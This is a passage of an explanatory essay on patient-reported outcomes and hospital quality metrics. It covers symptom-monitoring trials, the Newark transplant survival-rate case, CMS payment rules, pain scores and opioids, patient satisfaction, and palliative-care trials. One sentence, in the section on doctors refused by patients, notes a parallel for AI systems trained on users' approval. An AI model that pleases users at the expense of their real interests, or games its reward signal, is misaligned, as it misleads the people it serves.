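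The survival result drew the most attention. Basch, Deal and colleagues (2017), in *Overall Survival Results of a Trial Assessing Patient-Reported Outcomes for Symptom Monitoring*, reported median survival of 31.2 months with symptom monitoring and 26.0 without it (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), a larger gain than many cancer drugs achieve. To explain the difference, they suggested that nurses dealt with problems before they became serious and that patients could stay on chemotherapy longer (8.2 months against 6.3).

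However, the trial took place at one hospital, and the researchers hadn't originally planned to compare survival. They decided to do so before analysing the data, which is better than deciding afterwards, but the upper end of the interval was very close to 1. Other studies seemed to agree. The review *Additional Value of Patient-Reported Symptom Monitoring in Cancer Care* found six publications on survival, five of which reported a benefit.

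### PRO-TECT

PRO-TECT, the larger test, enrolled 1,191 people with metastatic cancer at 52 community cancer practices across 26 US states. Researchers randomised whole practices so that nurses didn't have to treat some of their patients one way and some another. Patients in the monitoring group reported their symptoms every week for up to a year, either online or by automated telephone call. About 17% of those enrolled had never used the internet, according to UNC Lineberger, the cancer centre that led the study.

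This time survival was the main endpoint, and monitoring made no detectable difference to it. Basch, Schrag and colleagues (2025), in *Symptom monitoring with electronic patient-reported outcomes during cancer treatment*, give a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.83 to 1.17). The other results favoured monitoring:

| Outcome | Monitoring | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until physical function worsened | 12.6 months | 8.5 months |
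| Median time until symptoms worsened | 12.7 months | 9.9 months |
| Median time until quality of life worsened | 15.6 months | 12.2 months |
| Average emergency visits in 12 months | 1.02 | 1.30 |

Chance is the simplest explanation for the difference in survival between the two trials. Their confidence intervals overlap, and two trials of the same treatment would give results at least this far apart about one time in six. Pooling the trials gives a hazard ratio of roughly 0.91 (0.80 to 1.02), which is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

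There may also be real differences between the trials. The New York patients were all starting chemotherapy, and tolerating it for longer could have extended their lives. Many PRO-TECT patients took newer targeted drugs or immunotherapy, for which this may matter less. PRO-TECT also overlapped with the pandemic, when nurses were scarce and may have had less time to act on alerts. Its survival analysis covered two years of follow-up, compared with about seven in New York, so it could have missed a later benefit. None of these explanations has been tested, and I give chance the most weight.

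A health service that looked only at survival would conclude that monitoring had failed, even though monitored patients kept their physical function for about four months longer. Basch and colleagues recommend that future trials use outcomes like function and emergency visits as main endpoints instead of mortality. They proposed this after missing their own endpoint, but the advice would have been sound beforehand, because monitoring is directly meant to relieve symptoms. PRO B, a trial of 924 people with advanced breast cancer that began in 2021, already had fatigue at six months as its main endpoint and survival as a secondary one, according to *Providers’ perspectives on implementing alert-based patient-reported outcome monitoring*.

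Survival is still useful as a check for harm, and the PRO-TECT results make it unlikely that monitoring raises the death rate by more than 17%. But a monitoring system will not necessarily help patients. *Examining the Effectiveness of Electronic Patient-Reported Outcomes in People With Cancer* found 14 papers that reported effects on symptoms, and only half showed an improvement after about six months.

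### When the sickest patients stop answering

Patients who feel terrible are less likely to fill in a questionnaire, which can make a harmful treatment look good. Suppose a new drug makes more patients ill than the standard drug does. Patients who are doing well score 70 on quality of life, and those who are doing badly score 30. If only the patients who are doing well respond, both groups average 70, and the results don't show the new drug's harm.

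| | Standard drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well (score 70) | 80 | 60 |
| Doing badly (score 30) | 20 | 40 |
| True average | 62 | 54 |
| Doing well and answered | 80 | 60 |
| Doing badly and answered | 15 | 4 |
| Average of the answers | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The new drug appears to raise quality of life by almost 4 points, but it actually lowers it by 8, enough for patients to notice. Only 64 patients answered in one group, compared with 95 in the other, which is a sign that the comparison may be misleading.

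Deaths can have the same effect even if every survivor answers. If 30 of the 40 patients doing badly on the new drug died, the average among its survivors would be 64.3, higher than the 62 on the standard drug.

Statisticians can estimate missing answers, but they have to assume something about why the answers are missing, and the data usually can't show whether that assumption is right. The FDA therefore asks companies to plan at least two further analyses that use different methods. In the example, assuming everyone who didn't answer was doing well would make the new drug look even better, while assuming they were doing badly would reveal the harm. It is much better to collect the answers, including from patients who have stopped the treatment.

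In PRO-TECT, patients completed 91.5% of the expected weekly surveys, a high rate for people with advanced cancer. But the researchers expected only about 38 surveys per patient over the year, largely because the surveys ended when treatment did, so the figure is weak evidence about patients who had become too ill for treatment. The benefits to function and quality of life remained significant in analyses that took deaths into account.

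### Answers from relatives

A relative can answer for a patient who can't. A 2002 review by Sneeuw and colleagues found that these proxies tended to report somewhat more problems than patients did, and that proxies were most useful on things they could see, such as whether the patient could walk. Doctors, by contrast, tend to underestimate symptoms.

The FDA discourages proxies from answering as if they were the patient and asks observers to report only what they can observe. A parent can report that a baby is crying, but not how much pain it feels. The EMA is more accepting of proxy reports and lists them among the usual ways of collecting patient-reported outcomes. The FDA's approach produces cleaner data, but it leaves researchers knowing less about people with dementia or severe brain damage, whose welfare is already the hardest to judge.

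### Patients who know what they are taking

Patients who know which treatment they are getting may report feeling better if it is the new drug and worse if it is not, because that is what they expect. The FDA says that unblinded trials are therefore rarely adequate to support a claim based on patients' reports.

The evidence on the size of this bias is mixed. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2014) examined 12 trials that randomised patients to blinded and unblinded comparisons of the same treatment. Lack of blinding exaggerated the reported benefit by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, or about 11 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20. Most of those trials tested acupuncture, though, where expectations may matter more than usual. A much larger study by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020) compared blinded with unblinded trials across many treatments and found no clear difference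 on average.

PRO-TECT could not blind its patients, who knew whether they were filling in weekly surveys, so some of the improvement in their reported function may reflect a feeling of being looked after. The fall in emergency visits is harder to explain that way. Neither the patients in these trials nor their nurses stood to gain or lose money from the answers, unlike hospitals whose payments later depended on pain scores.

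### Response shift

Even honest and complete answers can mislead if response shift has changed patients' standards. Suppose a woman rates her fatigue as 5 out of 10 both before and after radiotherapy. When asked to look back, she says her earlier fatigue was really only a 2, because she had no idea then how tired a person could be. By her new standard, her fatigue rose from 2 to 5, but her original ratings show no change.

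She has changed how she uses the scale, which is a measurement error on any account of welfare. Response shift can also involve a change in values, as when a keen runner becomes disabled and comes to care less about sport and more about friends. On a desire theory, he may be doing as well as he says, and a researcher who adjusted his score for the shift would introduce an error.

In a randomised trial, response shift does little damage if it affects both groups equally. But if one treatment makes patients sicker, they have more to adapt to, and their adaptation can hide the harm. Researchers sometimes ask patients to rate their earlier condition again, as in the fatigue example, and use the new rating as the starting point. But the FDA warns that patients' memories depend on how they feel when they answer. The woman may have remembered her earlier fatigue as mild only because she was so tired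 when the researcher asked.

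## Hospitals scored on survival, pain and satisfaction

American hospitals often have a financial stake in their patients' answers, unlike the nurses in the symptom-monitoring trials. Medicare scores hospitals on how many patients survive to a set date and on how patients rate their stay. A poor score can reduce a hospital's income, and could once lead to the closure of a transplant programme. Hospitals can raise these scores by improving care, but also by doing some things that don't help patients.

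### Darryl Young's transplant

On 21 September 2018, Darryl Young, who had heart failure, received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. In 2019 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained recordings of meetings at which the transplant team discussed keeping him alive to protect the programme's survival rate.

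In 2007, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, set quality standards for transplant programmes. If the number of a programme's patients alive a year after surgery fell too far below what CMS expected, the agency could audit the programme and end its Medicare funding. Over the next decade or so, more than 20 programmes lost that funding after CMS found deficiencies, and most of them shut. Another 40 signed improvement agreements, which typically cost a hospital $2 million or more.

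Newark transplanted hearts into 38 people in 2018. Six of them died within a year, so one-year survival was 84.2%, against 91.5% nationally for transplants between January 2016 and June 2018. If Young had died too, the rate would have dropped to 81.6%. With so few patients, one death matters a great deal. In a programme whose patients all faced the national average risk, chance would produce six or more deaths about one year in ten, but seven or more only about one year in 25. (This ignores how sick the patients were to begin with.)

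At a meeting in April 2019, a cardiologist asked about Young. Mark Zucker, the director of the heart and lung transplant programmes, said, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." A national registry was due to publish its next survival report on that date. Zucker told staff not to offer the family palliative care until September, when the year would be up. He called this "very unethical" but also "for the global good of the future transplant recipients". In July he said a hospital executive had agreed to house Young indefinitely "so that he doesn't become a mortality".

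Young's sister Andrea was his health care proxy, the person he had chosen to make decisions if he couldn't. She said doctors never explained how poor his outlook was. They also didn't tell her that he had a dangerous fungal infection, which they were treating by early March. She heard about it from a social worker in late May. Nobody asked what she wanted for his future care until late July, ten months after the operation. That conversation lasted about ten minutes and didn't cover a do-not-resuscitate order.

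It isn't clear that an honest conversation would have shortened Young's life. The family had not asked the hospital to stop treatment. A few weeks after the July conversation, Andrea Young said she wasn't ready to choose hospice, though she was considering a do-not-resuscitate order. The hospital had not required Young to record his wishes before surgery. The team withheld the chance to decide, and his daughter objected to that.

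Young may not have been the only patient affected. Yosry Awad, another heart recipient, went in for a routine biopsy two weeks before the first anniversary of his transplant, and doctors admitted him for high pressure in the heart. Three people familiar with the case said he was medically ready to leave before the anniversary. According to his record, he would stay until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". Awad told ProPublica he believed the hospital had kept him for his blood pressure and that he was grateful for his heart.

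### Findings, denials and a lawsuit

CMS sent inspectors after the article appeared. In December 2019 they concluded that the transplant programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious category of violation, ProPublica reported. They listed ten harmful or dangerous incidents between January 2018 and April 2019. Three patients had suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes. After the first two cases the hospital had recommended a review of its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but the inspectors found no evidence that the review had been done.

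The inspectors also examined the records of a patient whose dates matched Young's. Doctors had written "prognosis is not great" in March and "overall prognosis is poor" in June, but there was no evidence that they had told his next of kin.

The low survival rate was a good warning. According to the inspectors, much of the danger came from mistakes that the hospital had identified but failed to fix. If they were right, hiding a death from the statistics would have left future patients exposed to those mistakes. Zucker had argued that keeping Young alive would protect future patients, because the programme could not save anyone if it closed. That would be a serious argument if the bad year had been due to bad luck.

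The hospital made the required corrections but disputed some of the findings. It said the inspectors lacked the expertise to judge why patients had done badly, and that staff had kept Young's family informed. According to ProPublica, Zucker left after a year on administrative leave, and the hospital then announced that lawyers it had hired, working with transplant experts, had found Young's care neither unethical nor compromised by concern about survival rates. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recordings, though the hospital says the published extracts were taken out of context. Zucker said in a press release carried by InsiderNJ that nobody took adverse action over his privileges to practise at the hospital.

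The FBI and the state medical board also opened investigations, as ProPublica's *FBI Investigating Newark Beth Israel's Transplant Program for Possible Fraud* reported. Neither appears to have announced an outcome.

Young died on 12 September 2022, almost four years after the transplant. In 2024 his sister sued the hospital and members of the medical team for malpractice. She alleges that severely low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage, that the hospital had failed to act on its own safety recommendations, and that nobody asked her brother whether he had an advance directive, a record of his wishes about treatment. She also alleges that staff broke privacy law by sharing his details with journalists. Some of these allegations repeat what the inspectors found. The defendants had not yet answered in court when ProPublica reported the suit, and no ruling or settlement seems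 to have been reported since.

### The end of the survival requirement

CMS announced on 26 September 2019 that it would stop requiring transplant programmes to meet survival standards in order to keep their Medicare approval. The announcement came a week before ProPublica's article, so it wasn't a response to Newark. CMS (2019) said that programmes were potentially avoiding transplants for certain patients and that many organs were going unused. A surgeon who declines a risky patient or an imperfect kidney protects the programme's survival rate, but the patient stays on the waiting list and may die there without affecting that rate.

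ASTS's *CMS Removes Outcomes Requirement for Transplant Center Re-approval* (2019) welcomed the change on behalf of transplant surgeons. Others objected that CMS would no longer be able to spot failing programmes. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Regulatory Provisions to Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency* (2019) replied that the national registry would still publish survival rates every six months, that inspectors would still check how each programme dealt with harmful incidents, and that the agency would investigate complaints. New programmes still had to meet the survival standards for initial approval.

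The Newark case is evidence against relying on complaints. The hospital had a compliance hotline and an ethics team, but the inspectors noted that neither had received a complaint about a transplant patient. The people who were worried went to a journalist instead, and the inspectors cited the hospital because staff had shared patients' information with the journalist.

The change probably weakened the motive for keeping a patient alive to a particular date, since a bad year no longer threatened a programme's Medicare approval so directly. Some of the motive remains, because the rates are still public and hospitals care about their reputations.

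### Paying hospitals to transplant more kidneys

CMS has gone further with kidneys and now pays hospitals for transplant volume. The Increasing Organ Transplant Access model, which runs from July 2025 to June 2031, is compulsory for about half of eligible US kidney transplant hospitals. Each hospital gets a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the number of transplants it performs compared with its target, 20 for how readily it accepts offered organs, and 20 for graft survival, the share of transplanted kidneys still working.

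CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Financial Factsheet* gives the formulas. A hospital with 60 points or more receives the following for each transplant covered by Medicare:

Payment = $15,000 × (score − 60)/40

From the second year, a hospital with 40 points or fewer owes $2,000 × (40 − score)/40 per transplant. Scores in between have no effect on payment.

In June 2026 CMS changed how it awards points for graft survival. *Increasing Organ Transplant Access Performance Year 2 Model Update* (2026) gives 20 points to hospitals in the top eighth nationally and none to those in the bottom eighth, with six levels in between. The table applies the new scale to two example hospitals that the factsheet scored on the old one.

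| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants, as a share of target | 115% (50 points) | 75% (10 points) |
| Accepting organ offers | 10 points | 15 points |
| Graft survival, national percentile | 74th | 15th |
| Points for graft survival, old and new | 18, now 15 | 12, now 5 |
| Total score, old and new | 78, now 75 | 37, now 30 |
| Payment per Medicare transplant | Receives $6,750, now $5,625 | Owes $150, now $500 |

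Graft survival therefore counts for more than it did, but the number of transplants still counts most. A hospital with all 60 points for volume, 10 for accepting offers and none for graft survival would score 70 and receive $3,750 per transplant. A hospital with the best graft survival in the country (20 points), 10 points for accepting offers and 10 for volume would score 40 and receive nothing.

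Suppose one hospital performs 100 kidney transplants and 95% of the kidneys are working a year later, while another accepts riskier kidneys, performs 120 transplants and has 92% working. The second hospital has a lower kidney survival rate, but about 15 more of its patients are living with a working kidney. Most people whose kidney transplant fails can go back to dialysis, an option that people with a failed heart transplant don't have.

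The danger is that hospitals will use organs that fail early, or give organs to patients who won't benefit much. Hospitals had also warned CMS that an unadjusted survival rate would again reward them for choosing healthy patients, so the revised rate accounts for the risks of both donor and recipient. According to CMS (2026), the agency at first decided against the registry's method of adjustment, partly because it feared the method encouraged caution, but the final rule uses a modified version.

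The survival measure is also cumulative over all six years, so a kidney that fails in month 13 still counts against the hospital. Hospitals therefore gain much less from getting a patient past a single date. None of the 100 points depends on what patients say about their lives after the transplant.

### Deaths around day 30

The Newark case came to light because someone leaked recordings. If many hospitals were doing what Newark did, it should show up in the dates of patients' deaths. The usual deadline after most operations is 30 days, so researchers have looked for extra deaths just after day 30.

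Medical Xpress' *Spike in postoperative cardiac surgery deaths* (2014) describes a study by the anaesthesiologist Bryan Maxwell of more than 595,000 US admissions for heart surgery between 2005 and 2009. Patients still in hospital on day 30 had about a 1% risk of dying by day 31, compared with 0.63% to 0.81% on each day of the week before. This rise of about 35% was the largest day-to-day change in the first 60 days. Maxwell found no medical explanation and suggested that some doctors were putting off decisions to stop aggressive treatment.

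If that is right, the practice was rare. The jump amounts to two or three extra deaths among every 1,000 patients still in hospital on day 30, and most patients have gone home long before then. Delay also needn't be cynical, since a surgeon and a family might agree to try treatment for a month.

Hua and colleagues (2017) found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30 among bypass patients in New York and Massachusetts, which publish 30-day death rates. Smith and colleagues (2016) found no sign of delayed deaths after more than 200,000 operations at veterans' hospitals. Those hospitals have used 30-day mortality as a quality measure for over two decades, but they don't depend on Medicare payments, so their staff may have had less reason to manipulate it.

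The largest study is also the easiest to overrate. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. It compared each hospital's death rate on days 26 to 30 with its rate on days 31 to 35 and found no significant increase at any hospital.

As the paper describes the test, though, no hospital could have reached significance. The test ranked five daily death rates against five later ones. Even if every later day had been worse than every earlier day, the p-value would have been about 0.008, and the threshold, corrected for testing so many hospitals, was 0.00029. The paper also reports no visible change around day 30 in the survival curve for all the hospitals combined, but a rise as small as Maxwell's would be nearly impossible to see on such a curve. The data,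 like Maxwell's, cover only deaths in hospital.

The evidence against widespread gaming at day 30 therefore comes mainly from Hua's and Smith's studies. Neither provides much evidence about transplants, where the deadline was a year and a single death could bring in the regulator. A comparable test for transplants would count deaths in the weeks just before and after the one-year mark.

Counting deaths over a longer period does have advantages. In Japanese data on seven kinds of cancer surgery, *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator* found that a 30-day count caught only 39% to 53% of surgery-related deaths, and that it took 120 to 150 days to catch 90%. Early discharge can also shift deaths out of an in-hospital count. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a review, describes one study in which deaths in hospital fell for most conditions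 after hospitals' results became public, while deaths soon after discharge rose.

### Patients whom surgeons turn away

There is stronger evidence that doctors decline risky patients than that they keep dying ones alive, and declining is much easier. New York State began publishing death rates for heart surgery around 1990. When Burack and colleagues surveyed the state's heart surgeons later that decade, 62% of those who replied said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year, mainly because of public reporting. In Pennsylvania, which also published results, 63% of heart surgeons told Schneider and Epstein (1996) that they were less willing to operate on the sickest patients.

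Surgeons who dislike being graded have a reason to exaggerate in a survey, but treatment records are consistent with their answers. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* cites studies of patients whose hearts were too weak after a heart attack to pump enough blood to the body. These patients were less likely to have a procedure to open the blocked artery in states that publicly report outcomes. Some of those who went without it may have been too sick to benefit.

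Turning patients away can make a surgeon's results look better while more people die. A surgeon might see 900 patients with a 2% risk of dying in surgery and 100 with a 20% risk, which rises to 40% without surgery. Refusing those 100 would lower the surgeon's expected death rate from 3.8% to 2%, but raise expected deaths among all 1,000 patients from 38 to 58.

| | Everyone has surgery | Surgeons refuse the 100 |
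|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients who have surgery | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 18 of 900 (2.0%) |
| Deaths among patients refused | None refused | 40 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 38 | 58 |

Twenty more people die, even though the surgical death rate falls by almost half. Risk adjustment is supposed to prevent this by giving surgeons credit for difficult cases, but it works only if surgeons trust it.

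In the review of public reporting's effects, 12 of 22 studies found lower mortality, 7 found no significant effect, 2 had mixed results and 1 found harm. But in studies that count only patients who had an operation, lower mortality could reflect either better surgery or more cautious selection of patients. The study that found harm, by Dranove and colleagues, counted elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. Average mortality rose by 0.45 percentage points from a base of 33%, though the result was only marginally significant. Public reporting may well have improved care at some hospitals, but the share of favourable studies is a poor guide to how much.

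Publishing results is also meant to help patients choose a hospital. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a study of heart surgery in England, notes that patients generally don't use the figures for that.

### Pain as the fifth vital sign

Darryl Young counted as a success at one year, just like a patient who had gone home and returned to work. Asking patients about their care would distinguish between many such cases, though not his, since he couldn't have answered. In the 1990s American medicine began asking every patient about pain, and later tied payment to the answers.

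The campaign began because doctors were undertreating pain. Cleeland and colleagues (1994) surveyed outpatients with cancer in the United States and found that 42% of those in pain were getting inadequate painkillers. The following year James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, argued that doctors would treat pain properly if they checked it as carefully as the four vital signs (temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure). The society promoted pain as "the fifth vital sign". The veterans' health system adopted the idea in 1999, and from 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, required them to assess pain in all patients. Many hospitals asked patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10.

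Unlike a pulse, pain has to be reported by the patient, and a doctor can't decide how to treat it from a number alone. Mularski and colleagues (2006) compared 300 visits to a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles before it began recording pain as a vital sign with 300 visits afterward. The quality of pain treatment hadn't improved, and about half the patients who reported substantial pain got no new treatment for it.

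Vila and colleagues (2005) studied a Florida cancer hospital where staff gave painkillers according to the patient's pain score. Under this policy, patients were more satisfied with their pain relief, but cases of dangerous sedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of hospital care. The obvious response to a high score was a stronger dose, and the score didn't measure drowsiness. Such cases were still rare, and a before-and-after comparison at one hospital can't rule out other causes.

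### How pain questions entered hospital pay

Since 2006 a national survey called HCAHPS has asked recently discharged patients about their stay. It originally asked how often staff had controlled patients' pain well, and how often staff had done everything they could to help with it. Hospitals got credit for the share of patients who answered "always". Medicare began publishing the results in 2008 and in October 2012 began using them to help set hospitals' pay.

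Very little hospital funding depended directly on pain scores. By 2017 Medicare was withholding 2% of each hospital's basic payments and returning it according to performance. The survey made up a quarter of the total score, and pain questions made up about a tenth of the survey's share. Pain therefore determined about 0.05% of payments, or roughly $50,000 for a hospital that received $100 million, although bonuses could increase the sum somewhat. Doctors could still feel pressure if their employer tied their pay to patients' ratings.

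As deaths from opioids rose, doctors and politicians argued that the pain questions rewarded overprescribing. In 2016 CMS decided to stop using the pain scores to calculate hospital payments, starting in October 2017. It said it knew of no study linking the scores to prescribing but wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel. In 2018 it replaced the questions with new ones about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain. It removed those in 2019, after Congress passed a law against them.

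### What drove opioid prescribing

The payment rule came too late to have caused the rise in opioid prescribing, which peaked in 2012, the year the payments began. Publishing the scores, which began in 2008, could have contributed, but the direct evidence is weak. Lee and colleagues (2017) studied about 31,000 surgical patients at 47 Michigan hospitals and found no link between how many opioids a hospital prescribed after surgery and its pain scores. This suggests that hospitals had little to gain from prescribing more, though doctors may have believed otherwise. Nearly half of the 155 doctors who answered a survey by Zgierska and colleagues (2014) said that pressure for better ratings led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids and antibiotics.

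The fifth-vital-sign campaign is harder to rule out as a contributor to the rise in opioid prescribing, because it came earlier and changed what doctors thought good care was. The Joint Commission points out that opioid prescriptions had already risen from 76 million in 1991 to 97 million in 1997, well before its standards took effect. So the standards didn't start the rise, but they could still have sped it up.

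Drug marketing was a powerful separate cause. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996 and told doctors that the risk of addiction was very low. Sales grew from $48 million that year to more than $1 billion in 2000. The company pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risks.

The best evidence on marketing comes from five states that required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special three-part forms. Purdue expected the forms to discourage doctors and promoted OxyContin less there. Alpert and colleagues (2022) found that these states received about half as much OxyContin per person as other states after its launch, and that their overdose deaths grew more slowly for the next two decades. The Joint Commission's standards applied in every state, so they can't explain the difference, but they might have increased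 prescribing everywhere, which this comparison wouldn't detect.

The two causes were also connected. Purdue gave money to pain societies and paid for educational material that the Joint Commission distributed, including a guide that described doctors' fears of addiction as exaggerated. The campaign gave doctors a reason to treat more pain, and Purdue supplied a drug and reassurance that it was safe. The campaign probably made doctors more receptive to the marketing, and the survey questions probably added little.

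### Satisfied patients and mortality

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) used a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults, who rated their health care overall and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission. Among the roughly 36,000 adults with mortality data, the most satisfied had a 26% higher death rate than the least satisfied (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53).

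The study didn't test whether doctors who please their patients give them harmful treatment, though many readers drew that conclusion from it. It had no record of what patients had asked for, or of whether any treatment had contributed to a death. The extra care also looks too small to explain the result. The care bought with 9% more spending would have to be extraordinarily dangerous to raise the death rate by a quarter.

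Illness is a more plausible explanation. Someone with a serious disease sees doctors often, gets more of their attention and may come to value them more. The researchers adjusted for chronic diseases and for how patients rated their own health. When they left out the people in the worst health, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44, whereas it should have fallen if obvious illness were responsible. That is a fair reply, but such adjustments are crude and could miss, for instance, how advanced someone's cancer was. Xu and colleagues (2015) also objected that a single year's ratings may be a poor measure of care over the following years, and that the analysis counted deaths no doctor could have prevented.

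Comparisons between hospitals often contradict Fenton's result. Glickman and colleagues (2010) studied heart attack patients at 25 US hospitals and found lower death rates where patients were more satisfied, although people who died in hospital couldn't fill in the survey, which may inflate a bad hospital's ratings. Doyle and colleagues (2013) reviewed 55 studies and found that better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care. Fenton's result is therefore good evidence that a high rating doesn't guarantee good medicine, but it does little to show that satisfaction is dangerous.

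There is better evidence that patients give doctors lower ratings for refusing their requests. Jerant, Fenton and colleagues (2018) recorded what patients requested at about 1,300 visits to family doctors in California. Patients who were refused pain medication rated their doctor about 11 percentile points lower than patients whose request for it was granted. For referrals to a specialist, the gap was about 20 points. Some of those refusals were presumably good medicine, yet a doctor paid by ratings would lose money by making them. A similar problem arises for AI systems trained on users' approval.

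Antibiotics are a clearer case, because they do nothing for most coughs and colds. Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined more than 8,000 online consultations for these illnesses. 91% of patients prescribed an antibiotic gave their doctor the top rating, compared with 86% of those prescribed something else and 73% of those prescribed nothing.

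## Trials of care that put comfort and preferences first near death

In the early 1990s, doctors in American hospitals often prolonged dying patients' lives without knowing whether the patients wanted that. Researchers have since tested two remedies. Care that focuses on comfort from early in an illness tends to improve patients' lives a little and doesn't seem to shorten them. Asking people in advance what treatment they would want has mostly failed to change the care they get.

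### SUPPORT

The Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments (SUPPORT) enrolled 9,105 adults with at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses at five US teaching hospitals, and 47% died within six months. In the first phase, Connors, Dawson and colleagues observed 4,301 of these patients without intervening (*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, 1995). When a patient didn't want resuscitation, the doctor knew it only 47% of the time. Doctors wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of the patient's death, and 38% of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in intensive care. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had been in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

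Later interviews with relatives produced similar findings. *Perceptions by Family Members of the Dying Experience of Older and Seriously Ill Patients* reported that 55% of patients were conscious in their last three days, and that four in ten of those were in severe pain most of the time. Relatives tend to report somewhat more problems than patients do, so the true figures may be lower, but they are probably still worrying.

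In the second phase, researchers tried to fix this by giving doctors better information. They randomised the doctors of 4,804 patients by specialty group. Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and the risk of severe disability at two months. A trained nurse also met patients and families repeatedly, asked what they wanted, passed this on to the doctors and encouraged them to control pain.

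Almost nothing changed. Doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier or more often (adjusted ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.15), and patients spent about as many days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death (0.97, 0.87 to 1.07). Doctors may have become slightly better at knowing which patients didn't want resuscitation (1.22, 0.99 to 1.49). Pain was, if anything, a little worse (1.15, 1.00 to 1.33), even though the nurses had paid particular attention to it.

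The best clue to why SUPPORT failed is that 40% of patients in the intervention group discussed their wishes about resuscitation, compared with 37% of the others. The nurses were supposed to improve care by getting doctors and patients to talk, but they barely increased how often that happened. SUPPORT is therefore good evidence that supplying information doesn't change what hospitals do, but weak evidence about what would happen to patients if doctors followed their wishes, because the trial never brought that about.

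Connors and colleagues concluded that better opportunities to communicate might not be enough to change established practice, and called for "more proactive and forceful measures". Another analysis of SUPPORT's patients, by Pritchard and colleagues (1998), suggests how strong established practice was. Most patients said they would prefer to die at home, but most died in hospital. The local supply of hospital beds predicted where they died better than their preferences did.

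### Early palliative care in lung cancer

Palliative care treats symptoms and distress and helps patients make decisions. Doctors traditionally started it when other treatment had failed, and some feared that it hastened death. The oncologist Jennifer Temel tried starting it soon after diagnosis, alongside the usual cancer treatment.

Temel, Greer and colleagues (2010), in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, randomised 151 people at Massachusetts General Hospital. Those in the palliative care group saw a specialist doctor or nurse within three weeks and then at least monthly until they died. The others could see the palliative care team if they, their family or their oncologist asked. The main endpoint combined physical well-being, daily function and lung symptoms on a scale from 0 to 84. After 12 weeks the average score had risen by 2.3 points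 with palliative care and fallen by 2.3 points without it. In the palliative care group 16% had symptoms of depression, against 38% of the others, although about 18% of each group had received a new prescription for antidepressants.

Some of the sickest patients couldn't complete the questionnaires. Temel and colleagues had 12-week responses from 60 of the 77 patients assigned to palliative care but only 47 of the 74 assigned to standard care. The benefit remained when they replaced each missing score with the patient's score from the start of the trial. That is reassuring because this method assumes that missing patients hadn't got worse, which tends to favor the standard group, where more patients were missing.

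By the time of the analysis, 105 patients had died. Temel and colleagues classed care near death as aggressive if the patient had chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, never entered a hospice, or entered a hospice three days or less before dying. By this definition, 33% of those who died in the palliative care group received aggressive care, compared with 54% in the standard group (p = 0.05). In a second analysis of the trial, summarised in *Integration of Specialized Palliative Care with Oncological Treatment in Patients with Advanced Pancreatic Cancer*, the palliative care group had half the odds of receiving intravenous chemotherapy in the last two months of life.

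They also lived longer, with a median of 11.6 months against 8.9. After adjustment for age, sex and fitness, the hazard ratio for death was about 0.59 (0.39 to 0.88), which would be an excellent result for a cancer drug. Temel and colleagues suggested that better mood and quality of life, better-timed chemotherapy or earlier hospice care might explain the difference. But survival wasn't the main endpoint, and the trial was small, took place at one hospital and wasn't blinded. Ethan Basch's first trial of symptom monitoring had also found an unexpected survival benefit, which his larger trial didn't reproduce.

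### Was the survival gain real?

Early reviews did not establish whether palliative care lengthens life. Cochrane's *Early palliative care for adults with advanced cancer* (2017) pooled seven trials and found a small gain in quality of life. Four of the trials had survival data, which gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.56 to 1.28). A 2016 meta-analysis of 43 trials, with 12,731 patients who had various fatal illnesses, found a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.69 to 1.17), according to Oncology Nursing News' *Palliative Care Offers Substantial Benefits, But Improved Survival Not One of Them*. The ENABLE III trial compared starting palliative care immediately with starting three months later. *Individualized approach to palliative care integration for patients with metastatic non-small cell lung cancer* reports that 63% of the early group and 48% of the delayed group were alive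 after a year, but the difference in overall survival was not significant.

Researchers then ran trials with survival as the main endpoint. The table compares three of them with Temel's.

| Trial | Cancer | Patients | Median survival, early care v usual care | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2010 | Lung | 151 | 11.6 v 8.9 months | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.88) |
| Beijing, 2021 | Stomach and oesophagus | 328 | 14.8 v 11.9 months | 0.68 (0.51 to 0.90) |
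| Mexico City, 2024 (PACO) | Lung | 146 | 18.1 v 10.5 months | 0.67 (0.43 to 0.97) |
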